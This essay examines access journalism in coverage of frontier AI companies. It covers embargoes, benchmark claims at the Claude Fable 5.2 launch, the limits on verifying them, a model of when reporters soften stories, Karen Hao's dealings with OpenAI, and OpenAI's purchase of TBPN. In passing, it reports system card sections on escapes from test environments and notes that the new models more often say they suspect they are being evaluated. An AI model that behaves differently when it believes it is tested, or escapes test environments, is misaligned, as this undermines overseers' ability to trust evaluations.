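# Press Scrutiny of Frontier AI Companies and the Risk of Access Journalism

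## How an AI company's claim becomes news

Access journalism is reporting that depends on continued cooperation from the people or companies it covers. The term is mostly used as a criticism, by people who argue that a reporter who needs the next interview will go easy in today's story. Political and entertainment reporters have long faced this criticism. CJR, an American magazine about the press, devoted an issue to access, with pieces on the Pentagon, celebrity profiles and reporters who spend years covering a single corporation.

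Reporters who cover frontier AI companies now face the same charge. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. When a model comes out, its maker knows far more about it than anyone else, and much of what the public first hears about it starts as a statement by the maker.

Some of these statements are capability claims, about what a model can do, and others are safety claims, about a model's risks or how well its developer tests and controls them. Anthropic made both kinds when it announced Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It made the safety claim that the model's level of misaligned behaviour (such as deception or helping a user do harm) was low and similar to that of an earlier model. It also made the capability claim that a small model Mythos 5 had trained did better than one recently published in *Science*.

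Capability claims often come as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark, has 2,500 very hard questions. The score depends on both the model and the test setup, meaning the instructions, tools and software around the model. A reference page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% when it could only reason and 64.7% when it could also search the web and run code. Because the setup alone changed the score by about eight points, readers need to know the setup to interpret a score in a headline.

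A company usually gives the fullest account of its own evidence in the system card, the document it publishes with a model to report its own tests of capability and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 begins with the model's strengths and the safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Cards cover many topics. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's reading of the card for the next version, goes through sections on biological threats, hacking, honesty and escapes from test environments, along with results from two outside bodies, the evaluation group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute. Companies also revise the cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 lists corrections from two days after the launch, including one to the setting at which the model did best on a benchmark. The corrections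 were small, but anyone writing on launch day had only the uncorrected text.

### What a company can grant or withhold

A company owes reporters very little, so most of what it gives them is a favour it can stop giving. In CJR's *One Company, One Beat*, Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon for the *Washington Post*, describes big company events with demonstrations, food and one-on-one interviews already set up. Outside its earnings reports, O'Donovan says, such a company doesn't have to tell reporters anything. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, says that companies differ in how freely they offer executives, and that a good reporter should be able to get stories with access or without it. Brooks Barnes of the *New York Times* never asks Disney whether it will make someone available. Barnes tells the company that the story is coming and invites its side. (This probably works better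 for the *Times* than it would for a newsletter with two staff.)

AI companies can offer journalists an interview with the chief executive, a visit to the offices, or an exclusive that lets one outlet publish before the rest. They can also offer early use of a model. Anthropic gave some customers Fable 5 before its release and published their comments at the launch. It also gave Fable 5.1 early to Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models, according to a post by the firm carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). So outside scorers can depend on access too. The programmer Simon Willison, who had no early copy of Fable 5, reports in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (2026) that he tested it for about five and a half hours after its release, which was enough for him to call it slow, expensive and hard to stump.

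An embargo is an agreement to receive information early in return for not publishing it before a set time. Suppose a company sends its announcement and system card to six reporters on a Friday, for release at noon on Monday. The reporters get a weekend to read a long technical document that they might otherwise have to skim in twenty minutes. But they generally can't show it to a specialist who hasn't accepted the same terms, and a specialist without access to the model couldn't run any tests anyway. The model and the stories come out together at noon on Monday, so outsiders without early access can't test the model before the public reads about it. A reporter who wants to wait for such tests has to let five competitors publish first.

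Readers can rarely tell whether a story began with an embargo. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), a *Fortune* story about Fable 5, has a time stamp of exactly 1:00 PM on launch day. This could be because of an embargo or because an editor schedules stories on the hour.

### One launch: Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, available only to approved organisations.

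*Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's developer account on X first announced the model at 19:04 UTC, in a one-sentence post. The post said the model was up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1 and cost $8 and $40 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), down from $10 and $50. A table of benchmark scores followed thirty seconds later. Vonk's own post is timestamped 19:15 and labels the speed figure "Anthropic's claim".

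The full announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), claimed much more. The company wrote that, before the release, the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. (Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step.) Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared Fable's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The small print qualifies these comparisons. Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, and each laboratory used its own tasks on one hacking test. Anthropic marks only one row, the robotics test RoboDojo Sim, as run internally, and refers readers to the system card for method.

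VentureBeat published a story 51 minutes after the first post. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, called the results "nothing short of impressive" and reported new high scores on "third-party benchmarks". That phrase could mislead readers, because third parties may write the tests, but the scores in the story came mostly from Anthropic's launch comparison. Later in the story, Franzen was more careful, noting that Anthropic selected the customer testimonials, that the effort settings were unequal, and that some rows had no score for Carbon. Franzen also included useful cost figures from the system card. A FrontierCode task cost $6.72 on average at the High setting and $44.70 at the maximum, where the model scored lower than it did one setting below.

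TechCrunch covered the release differently that day, in a story that Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) excerpted at length. The story discussed the release alongside a recent METR report, which estimated that internal models were roughly doubling the pace of Anthropic's AI progress. It also quoted Anthropic's awkward admission that the new models say more often than recent ones did that they suspect they are being evaluated, which makes it harder to know how they will act in real use.

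At 11:21 that night, Eastern time, Gangwar (2026) wrote in Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that the model "performs much better than any Anthropic model released before it", without attributing the claim. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had included nearly the same claim about Fable 5 but added "the company says". Gangwar did more than repeat the company's claims, and reminded readers that the US government had once forced it to pull earlier versions. But the headline was partly about big gains in robotics, and the only robotics score in Anthropic's table is for RoboDojo Sim, the test that Anthropic ran itself, where the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%.

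On launch day, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the outside firm Artificial Analysis, also put the model at 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index, first of 74. Two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the leaders at 58 and 57, so the general claim of a large improvement held up. Five of the index's nine tests, with 60% of the weight, also appear in some form in Anthropic's table. None of the nine covers robotics. A hurried reporter could also have mistaken the 65 for a step back, because the firm had given the older Fable 5.1 a 66 in September. The two scores aren't comparable because the firm rebuilt the index in between.

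Other checks took longer. A week after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes the model was not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5. Anthropic itself recommends Opus for most everyday work. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work tasks, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard for an employee. Late in the month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked a newer OpenAI model first on their own benchmark and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Hong's result is consistent with the launch scores, but a reader who had seen only those scores would probably have expected a different one.

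| Figure or finding for Fable 5.2 | Who published it | When |
|---|---|---|
| $8 and $40 per million tokens | Anthropic | Launch |
| Up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Launch |
| 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 | Anthropic, on a test by the software company Cognition | Launch |
| 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Anthropic, on an outside test | Launch |
| 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim | Anthropic, from its own run | Launch |
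| $6.72 per FrontierCode task at High effort | Anthropic, in the system card | Launch |
| 65 on the Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Launch day |
| Below Epoch's standard for an employee | Hong | Eight days later |

### Who can check which claim

How much a reporter has to take on trust depends on the kind of claim. A computer-checked proof requires the least trust. Anyone with the files and a proof-checking program can confirm that each step of the Fermat proof follows, though they should also read the statement at the top to be sure it is Fermat's theorem and not something easier. The files can't confirm the "30 hours" or how much people helped, so for those a reporter has only Anthropic's word or its logs.

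In principle, anyone with access to the model can rerun a benchmark, but doing so takes money and access to the questions and answers. At Anthropic's list price, the output alone from Artificial Analysis' run of the index costs about $11,000, and 60% of that index rests on private test sets or held-out answers. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the answers, but it also means that only those who hold them can rerun the tests. The company's own terms can also prevent independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

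Testers of Fable 5 also had to decide what counted as its answer. When its safeguards flagged a question, an older model, Opus 4.8, could answer instead. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when those substitute answers counted, but much lower when testers scored refusals as failures. Anthropic said substitutions occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded them in about 8% of its test tasks, mostly science questions. Both figures can be right because ordinary use differs from testing, but a reporter writing about test scores needs the 8% figure.

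Even paying customers cannot check some claims. The hacking and protein-design scores in the Fable 5.2 table belong to Mythos 5.2, which only approved organisations can use. Results from an unreleased model are even harder to check. Before Fable 5, Axios noted, only a handful of organisations could use a model of its class, so everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic and those organisations reported. The claim about beating the model in *Science* came with a promise to publish the results in the coming months. Until then, a reporter could do little more than attribute the claim or leave it out.

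Claims about internal safety practice are the hardest to check, because they concern what people did and decided inside the company. Employees know, and so do outsiders to whom the company shows documents. Mowshowitz could argue with Anthropic's safety judgements only as far as the system card gave grounds for them. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold, disputed its decision on an autonomy threshold, and complained that it was unclear what result would have crossed the biology threshold. A careful reader outside the company can notice that such information is missing, but getting it takes someone at the company who is willing to talk.

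Reporters therefore need the company most when its claims are hardest to check, and the worry about access is strongest there. The Fable 5.2 stories can't show whether that worry is justified. A reporter may leave out "the company says" to stay on good terms with Anthropic, or just because they are filing late at night. Settling the matter would require knowing whether wanting future access changes what reporters write, omit or fail to check, and whether the same reporters, with the same deadlines, would have done better without that motive.

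## The case that dependence on access weakens reporting

In *The Watchdog That Didn't Bark* (2014), a book about the business press before the financial crisis, former *Wall Street Journal* reporter Dean Starkman argued that access changes reporting. He contrasts access reporting with accountability reporting, which investigates powerful institutions by relying largely on documents, former insiders and the people affected. He listed the differences in an interview for Corporate Crime Reporter's *Dean Starkman and The Watchdog that Didn't Bark*.

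| Feature | Access reporting | Accountability reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Elites, from the top down | Dissidents, from the bottom up |
| Speed and length | Fast and short | Slow and long |
| Output | Many stories | Fewer and better ones |
| Audience | Investors, a niche market | The public, a mass market |
| Views | Orthodox | Heterodox |
| Stance towards management | Friendly | Unfriendly |
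| Form | Main facts first | Storytelling |
| Tone | Functional | Moralistic |

These features plausibly go together. A reporter who owes an editor six stories a week has no time to track down a loan officer who quit in disgust, so they ring an executive. The executive talks about growth and market share, which investors also want to read about. In a review of the book, Usher (2014) takes its central complaint to be that reporters adopt the investor's point of view, because a reporter who asks only whether a mortgage lender will meet its forecast may never ask what happens to the borrowers. Starkman's example of very close access is *Too Big to Fail*, Andrew Ross Sorkin's book about the crisis. Sorkin knew the bank chiefs well enough to describe how they felt from day to day, and they continued to celebrate him even though the book criticised their decisions.

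But the list combines access with other differences between the two kinds of reporting. A story's length and the time spent on it don't determine how friendly it is to its subject. Speed and audience depend heavily on a newsroom's budget and readers, and Starkman blamed deregulation and the press's money troubles, alongside access, for the disappearance of investigative reporting. Robert Jensen, a journalism professor, doubts that the two kinds are very different. In Resilience's *Reviewing The Watchdog That Didn't Bark* (2014), he objects that accountability reporters also quote mainly dissidents who accept the existing economic system. The table also only describes two styles. To show that access causes the friendlier one, Starkman's side needs to explain why dealing with a company would make a reporter go easy on it.

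### A trade that nobody has to propose

In 2003, the economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales argued that companies can offer reporters private information in return for good coverage. They thought this exchange distorts business news more than pressure from owners or advertisers does, according to Talking Biz News' *How did the media miss the Enron scandal?* (2006). Xu (2024) writes in *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* that the incentive can be implicit, because reporters may feel obliged to repay access with a favourable account.

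Companies can shape coverage by choosing which reporters get access. For example, a press officer with one interview to give and ten reporters who want it might choose someone whose recent stories seemed fair, which to a press officer tends to mean favorable. The other nine notice who was chosen. After a few rounds, the reporters with exclusives may be the ones whose instincts already suited the company, even though nobody told them what to write. *Playing favorites and what that means* (Hester, 2012) describes the pattern in business news as a cycle in which reporters with good sources break stories and make their names, and newcomers find it harder to catch up.

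Surveys suggest that both halves of the trade exist. Call, Emett and colleagues, in *Meet the press*, surveyed 462 financial journalists and found that they routinely use private phone calls with management and often face negative consequences for unflattering articles. LeCompte, in *How Financial Journalists Work*, gives figures from an earlier version of the paper. Some 63% said they were very likely to use private contacts with management when covering a firm, and 79% said that exclusive content was very important to how their employers judged them. After a negative article, 53% thought it very likely that they would hear from the firm's media relations officer, but only 22% thought it very likely that they would lose access to management. So an annoyed phone call is a much more usual penalty than exile. (About nine in ten of the journalists who received the survey didn't answer it, and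 those who did may be unusually scrupulous.)

Dyck and Zingales also argued that during a boom, reporters have fewer sources who know something damaging about a company and want it published. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reason to look for bad news, but betting against shares is riskier in a boom, so fewer people do it. Reporters then presumably rely more on the company itself. If that is right, the trade of access for favorable coverage should benefit companies most when investors are most excited.

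### What a reporter can give in return

Reporters can favour a company in return for access without writing anything false. The mildest way is to soften the wording, for example by writing that a model "struggled" with a test rather than "failed" it. Researchers can measure this by comparing stories about the same event. Xu did so for company mergers and found that reporters with ties to the buyer used fewer negative words.

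Stories that a reporter never pursues are much harder to study, because they leave no text to count. Suppose a reporter hears that a company rushed a safety test. Confirming it might take ten phone calls, several to people the company doesn't want the reporter to call. A reporter due to interview the chief executive next Thursday would be tempted to put off the calls until Friday, and then until after the next launch. This effect probably harms the public most, since readers who can allow for gentle wording in an article have no way to correct for one that was never written.

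Reporters can also adopt the company's view of which questions matter. A story about which laboratory is ahead may be accurate in every sentence without addressing whether that laboratory tested its model properly. Morgenson (2004), in *When Bull Market Myths Unravel*, recalls that during the stock bubble of the 1990s some financial journalists became forceful defenders of management and refused to question executives, in print or in interviews. By then they had also stopped checking claims. Reporters can do this even when they don't believe the company, by printing a number they privately doubt and adding "the company says".

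Bode (2026), in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, criticizes stories that only relay what a chief executive said. Examples include a TechRadar headline in which OpenAI's Sam Altman predicts superintelligence within the year and a *Fortune* headline in which he calls Gen Z the "luckiest" kids in history. Bode's mock rules for the genre forbid reporters from challenging the executive directly, even one with a long history of false promises, or supplying useful history about what the executive said before. When Elon Musk offered to help pay the salaries of American airport-security staff, several outlets repeated the offer, and Bode found none that mentioned Musk's record of erratic behaviour and false promises.

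The complaint is easy to recognise, though Bode shows selected headlines and doesn't count how often such stories appear. It is also weaker evidence about access than it seems, because anyone can write up a remark from a podcast, and many of these stories probably exist because they take half an hour to write. Bode mostly blames media consolidation and decades of habit. Access matters more when the reporter got the interview personally, because a paragraph about the interviewee's wrong prediction last year could lose them the next interview.

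### When softening pays

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates when a reporter does better by going easy on a company. It measures everything in points, each worth as much to the reporter's career as one ordinary exclusive.

Suppose a critical story is worth 5 points more to a reporter than a soft version, and access to the company is worth 2 points a month more than covering it from outside. If the critical version runs, there is a 50% chance that the company permanently cuts the reporter off; if the soft version runs, the reporter keeps access. The reporter also has a 10% chance each month of leaving the beat, after which access is worth nothing. Next month's access therefore counts at 90% of its value, the month after at 81%, and so on. The sum 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … comes to 9 months' worth, so future access is worth 2 × 9 = 18 points. A 50% chance of losing those 18 points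 is an expected loss of 9, which is more than the 5 points gained from the critical story, so the reporter does better by running the soft version.

Write *g* for the gain from the critical story, *p* for the chance of being cut off, *a* for the monthly value of access and *s* for the chance of still being on the beat a month later. Softening pays whenever

*g* < *p* × *a* × *s* / (1 − *s*).

| Situation (invented numbers) | Gain now | Value of access per month | Chance of losing it | Expected loss | Better choice |
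|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 2 | 50% | 9 | Soften |
| Rival sources supply half of what the company does | 5 | 1 | 50% | 4.5 | Publish |
| Editor backs the reporter | 7 | 1.5 | 50% | 6.75 | Publish |
| Company can easily replace the reporter | 5 | 2 | 80% | 14.4 | Soften |
| Very big story | 20 | 2 | 50% | 9 | Publish |

Reporters depend less on a company when they have other sources, such as former employees, competitors and court documents. Editors can help by rewarding critical stories and not holding every missed exclusive against the reporter. But this only shifts part of the loss from the reporter to the newsroom. The outlet still misses those exclusives, and if it is short of money, it may not accept that for long.

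Since future access is worth 18 points at most, an outlet will run a story worth 20 even if the company is certain to retaliate. On these assumptions, access journalism would mostly reduce the number of middling stories, not bury enormous scandals as critics sometimes suggest. *Reputation and news suppression in the media industry* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2018) finds a similar pattern with a different motive. The outlets in its model care about their reputation for quality, and when they compete, they publish precise information but withhold weaker signals that would still have informed readers.

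Middling stories can also add up. Five stories worth 5 points each, published together, would be worth running even if the reporter were certain to lose access, but a reporter who decides about them one at a time will soften all five. This may be one reason damaging material about a company so often comes out in a book.

The model leaves out readers, who might notice soft coverage and go elsewhere. It also leaves out what a company that wants publicity loses by refusing to talk to a large newspaper. Reporters rarely make this calculation, but the model's prediction can still hold if press officers keep giving access to those who behave as though they had.

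### Why AI companies may have more leverage than most

A reporter who covers frontier AI and falls out with OpenAI loses a large share of the beat, while a restaurant reporter who falls out with one chain still has hundreds of others to write about. Each month of access to any one AI company is therefore worth a lot to a reporter.

Frontier AI companies hold much of the evidence about themselves, which raises the risk of access journalism. Nieman Reports' *Reporting on Business* contrasts corporate reporters with those who cover government and can use public-records laws and open meetings. Publicly traded companies must publish their finances, but according to the article, Enron and too many others wrote these reports to obfuscate. Reporters can't use public-records laws to get the minutes of an AI company's safety meetings, and the company would prefer to choose which insiders talk to them.

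Competition for exclusives makes a company's threat to withdraw access more believable, because the company can give the interview to another outlet. The journalist Karen Hao told Cadwalladr (2026), in *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'*, that technology companies prey on the weakness of journalism as a business, since many publications rely on scoops for traffic and subscriptions. A company that can reach an audience without the press also loses less by cutting off a reporter. Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don't Apply. We're Not a Typical Company* (2026) recounts that OpenAI bought a show and promised to preserve its editorial independence. Announcing the purchase, the executive Fidji Simo said that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us".

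A company can retaliate against journalists who had nothing to do with the story it disliked. According to Talking Biz News, Disney stopped entertainment reporters at the *Los Angeles Times* from reviewing its holiday films because it disliked the paper's business coverage of its dealings with the city of Anaheim. A reporter in that position has to consider colleagues' access as well as their own. Companies can also apply milder pressure. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that after NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofit critics, the company complained privately to the network that a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had paid the story's author. Asking who pays a journalist is reasonable, and the episode doesn't show that NBC changed its coverage, but such a complaint gives an editor another thing to consider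 before running the next critical story.

### Karen Hao and OpenAI

In 2019 Hao was an early-career reporter at *MIT Technology Review*. Her editor suggested a profile of OpenAI, which was just starting to get noticed, and she got the job because the laboratory didn't seem important enough for the senior AI reporter. She spent three days there. OpenAI presented itself as open and transparent, so she was surprised, she told Cadwalladr, by how tightly it controlled what she saw and whom she could talk to. Early in her first meeting, she asked Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, why they should spend billions of dollars on this particular problem. Hao had expected the question to be easy, but Brockman paused for about 12 seconds, and she started asking harder ones.

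Her article, published in February 2020, found that OpenAI's conduct in private didn't match what it said in public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reported that week. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm that limited investors to a 100-fold return, and soon afterwards it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Critics accused it of overstating its achievements and of overdramatising GPT-2, an early language model, by withholding the code. The company had also grown more secretive while still seeking publicity.

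Hao thinks she was "quite nice" to OpenAI. The company disagreed and, according to The Nation (2025), refused to speak with her for three years. She later learned that Altman had emailed staff to say that the article was bad and would affect fundraising, but that a public fight would only raise her profile. At the time, she wondered whether she had misunderstood her job. Her mentors told her that she wasn't supposed to shape her coverage to keep access, and that there would always be another way to get information.

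The critical article also depended on access, since Hao gathered much of its material inside OpenAI's office. But she was new, didn't yet know how access journalism worked, and had no long relationship with OpenAI to protect. A more experienced reporter who saw the same things might have foreseen the penalty and written a gentler profile, and readers would have had no way to know it had been softened.

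OpenAI seemed to relent when Hao began work on *Empire of AI*. In a Mashable interview reposted by CCStartup as *'Empire of AI' author on OpenAI's cult of AGI* (2025), she said that the company agreed to cooperate even though she had warned it that she would be critical. During almost six months of talks, she hesitated to contact employees directly and began to wonder whether the company was using its cooperation as a "carrot" to influence how many people she approached. She was running out of time, so she started emailing them anyway. OpenAI then pulled out, and The Nation reports that its communications team withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its headquarters. Hao's theory is that her emails annoyed the company, which had other books to choose from. Altman later posted that OpenAI had participated in only two books, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance.

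Those six months support the access argument better than the three years of silence do. While OpenAI refused to speak to her, Hao had nothing to lose by calling its employees. Once it offered interviews, she put off reporting she had planned, although she already had good reason to distrust the company. There is no sign that she softened what she wrote, but some of the delayed reporting might never have happened if the company had kept talking until her deadline.

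Hao went on to interview more than 250 people for the book, many from inside OpenAI. She also wrote about content moderators and data centres in the Global South, subjects on which the company's press office could have given her little help. Altman never gave her an interview, according to NPR's *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book "Empire of AI"* (2025). Hao says that losing the company's cooperation made it harder to represent its perspective accurately, but that it also made her report more aggressively and made the book stronger.

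Hagey's book, *The Optimist*, was published on the same day in May 2025, which allows a rough comparison. Hagey had access to Altman and to his family and friends. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* said that Hao's distance gave her account "more bite", but that Hagey's was no hagiography and both books revealed disturbing traits in Altman. Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao corroborated, and often expanded on, virtually everything in Hagey. So a reporter could get the story without the company's help, and one who had that help could still write a critical book. However, the model predicts the least softening for large, one-off projects such as books.

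Most of what anyone knows about these dealings comes from Hao, and her explanation of why OpenAI pulled out is a guess, as she says. She was also unusually well placed to keep reporting after losing access. She had supportive mentors, a later job at the *Wall Street Journal*, and a book that gave her years to find other sources. A reporter on a small site who loses the same access may move to another beat without ever being interviewed about it. Hao's sources were also far more useful for learning how OpenAI's leaders treated people than for checking whether a new model's test scores were right.

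## The case that access is not the main problem

Some journalists think access makes reporting better, because a reporter inside a company learns things that nobody outside could tell them. Other people agree that AI companies distort coverage but blame money and the companies' own media more than access. Someone could accept either argument without the other.

### What a reporter can learn inside

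Steven Levy has covered technology for more than four decades and writes for *Wired*. In May 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked him about the worry that reporters overhype AI by repeating what executives say. Levy said he didn't think AI was overhyped. He said he didn't need a PR person from Anthropic to tell him that language models were a big deal, because anyone who used one could see it do things that computers couldn't do a few years earlier.

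Other journalists have tried the products and been less impressed. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview from April 2026, the host said that the site's staff spend much of their time asking whether AI products work, and that in many cases the products don't yet do what they are supposed to. Both journalists could be right, because Levy was comparing models with older computers and the host was comparing products with the promises made for them. Trying a model therefore helps reporters judge claims about its capabilities, though they still have to decide what to compare it with. Trying it tells them very little about whether the developer rushed a safety test.

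Levy reports from inside companies to answer that kind of question. He sat in on meetings at Anthropic and interviewed Dario Amodei, its chief executive, several times. He hadn't expected the company's own use of its AI, Claude, to become a theme of his article, but it came up in one meeting after another. For a story about Microsoft, he used his invitation to ask for interviews about anticompetitive behaviour, including conduct towards the messaging company Slack that the European Union was investigating. The story was mostly about Microsoft's success, but Levy says it contained things the company wouldn't have chosen to include. He also interviews critics and other outsiders. He thinks a reporter with access should supply details about how a company works that people on any side of the debate can use.

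People inside AI companies decide what to train a model on, which safety tests to run and whether a bad result should delay a launch. A reporter who turns down every invitation on principle will probably know less about those decisions than one who accepts some. How much less depends on the reporter's other sources, and Karen Hao found many OpenAI employees willing to talk without the press office's help. Companies also choose which meetings they invite reporters to. But a reporter can accept an invitation and call former employees too, which is roughly what Levy recommends.

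Levy's account also includes some of the things that worry critics of access journalism. He says he doesn't go into a company to "trash" it, that he tells the company where his story is heading, and that his reputation for fair stories probably helps him get in. He may well deserve that reputation, but an equally fair and much harsher reporter might not have got into those meetings.

His experience with Facebook suggests that favourable coverage may not secure much further access. After he published a book about the company, Facebook told him that he had done a fair job and that nobody would ever get such access again. He didn't interview its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for the next five years, although the two had exchanged friendly texts about the book.

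In the simple model of softening, a reporter who writes the soft version keeps their access. If the company instead cuts off 50% of reporters after a critical story and 30% after a soft one, the critical story adds only 20 percentage points to the risk of losing access. Since access is worth 18 points, the expected loss is 3.6 points, which is less than the 5 points the reporter gains by publishing the critical story. The reporter therefore does better by not softening. Reporters have less reason to please a company that cuts off reporters for reasons unrelated to coverage.

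### The *New Yorker* investigation of Sam Altman

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the *New Yorker*. It took a year and a half and ran to more than 17,000 words. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said he and Marantz had reviewed undisclosed internal memos, obtained more than 200 pages of documents and interviewed more than 100 people. Farrow also spoke to Altman about a dozen times.

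People already knew that OpenAI's board had fired Altman in 2023 over alleged dishonesty and that he had returned within days, but they knew little about the specific allegations until the documents helped fill in the details. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Amodei, had compiled memos that the article described as an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations. Both men later left to found AI companies, so they had their own reasons to think badly of Altman. The memos can show what his colleagues alleged at the time, but they don't establish that the allegations were true.

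The law firm WilmerHale investigated the events around the firing, but Farrow told The Verge that it gave its findings only in oral briefings, so there was no report to obtain. OpenAI published a press release of about 800 words. To learn how the inquiry had worked, the reporters had to find people who knew about it. Many sources were nervous at first about going on the record, but Farrow says they became much more open over the 18 months.

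The conversations with Altman also produced an answer that the reporters could check. They asked whether anyone besides the two board members who oversaw the inquiry had received the oral briefing. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received it. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie. Farrow thinks the statement was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed. Altman also attributed the wider complaint to his wish to please people and his dislike of conflict. He said this had caused problems earlier in his career and that he had at least partly moved past it.

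| Evidence | What it added |
|---|---|
| Internal memos and other documents | Specific allegations that colleagues had made against Altman |
| Interviews with more than 100 people | How the law firm's inquiry worked, and criticism on the record |
| About a dozen conversations with Altman | His explanation, a partial admission, and an assurance to check against other sources |

Farrow says he spent many hours listening to Altman and dropped some material after Altman persuaded him that it could be sensationalist even if true. The cuts could have made the article more accurate or just gentler, and readers can't judge which without seeing what was removed. Still, the published article was plainly not a favour to Altman. Farrow, best known for exposing the film producer Harvey Weinstein, also needed OpenAI's goodwill less than a reporter who covers the company every week.

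The investigation supports Levy's view that a reporter can use access without giving praise in return. It also took two experienced reporters 18 months, which most newsrooms could not afford even if every AI company gave them access.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

On April 2, 2026, OpenAI bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN) and promised to preserve the show's editorial independence. The hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, came from start-ups, not journalism, and stream for three hours every weekday. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) describes friendly interviews with technology executives, industry gossip and a giant gong the hosts bang to celebrate funding rounds. The audience is small, at around 70,000 viewers an episode, but it includes many founders, investors and executives.

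OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid for TBPN. Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, cites a *Financial Times* report that put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. The show's 2025 revenue was about $5 million, so even $100 million would be 20 times that. Its revenue target for 2026 was around $30 million according to Shontell, or $15 million according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. Neither target matters much to OpenAI, because TBPN is winding down its advertising business and OpenAI presumably wanted the hosts and their audience.

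OpenAI (2026) announced that TBPN would sit in its strategy organisation and report to Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. Fidji Simo wrote that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and that the agreement explicitly protected this. In the same message, she said she looked forward to using the hosts' talent for communications and marketing outside the show.

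Lehane argued that OpenAI had a selfish reason to keep the promise. He told Semafor that the show would be more effective the more independent it was and the more people recognised this (*OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem*, 2026). The argument is partly convincing, since viewers might leave a show that sounded like an advertisement. But it works best for small criticisms, which do OpenAI little harm and make the show look independent. It gives OpenAI much less reason to allow a story that could damage a fundraising round.

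The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argues that the promises contradict each other. OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff, so in The Decoder's view an outlet that reports to OpenAI's communications side can't be independent, whatever freedom it has at first. Closing the advertising business probably makes this worse, because the hosts lose the income that didn't come from OpenAI. Coogan answered that the show is live and that he and Hays don't have to run anything past anyone. That makes it hard for OpenAI to edit an episode, but the hosts may still think about their employer before they speak.

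Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, thought the promise of independence was irrelevant. Gold and Stelter report in *OpenAI isn’t just buying a podcast — it’s buying influence* that he asked whether anyone could imagine TBPN doing a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI, and said such work wasn't "in the show's DNA". If Peers is right, the purchase is a poor example of an owner corrupting journalism, because the show did little critical journalism before the sale. Altman had known Coogan for about 13 years, had invested in his first company and had appeared on the show several times before OpenAI bought it.

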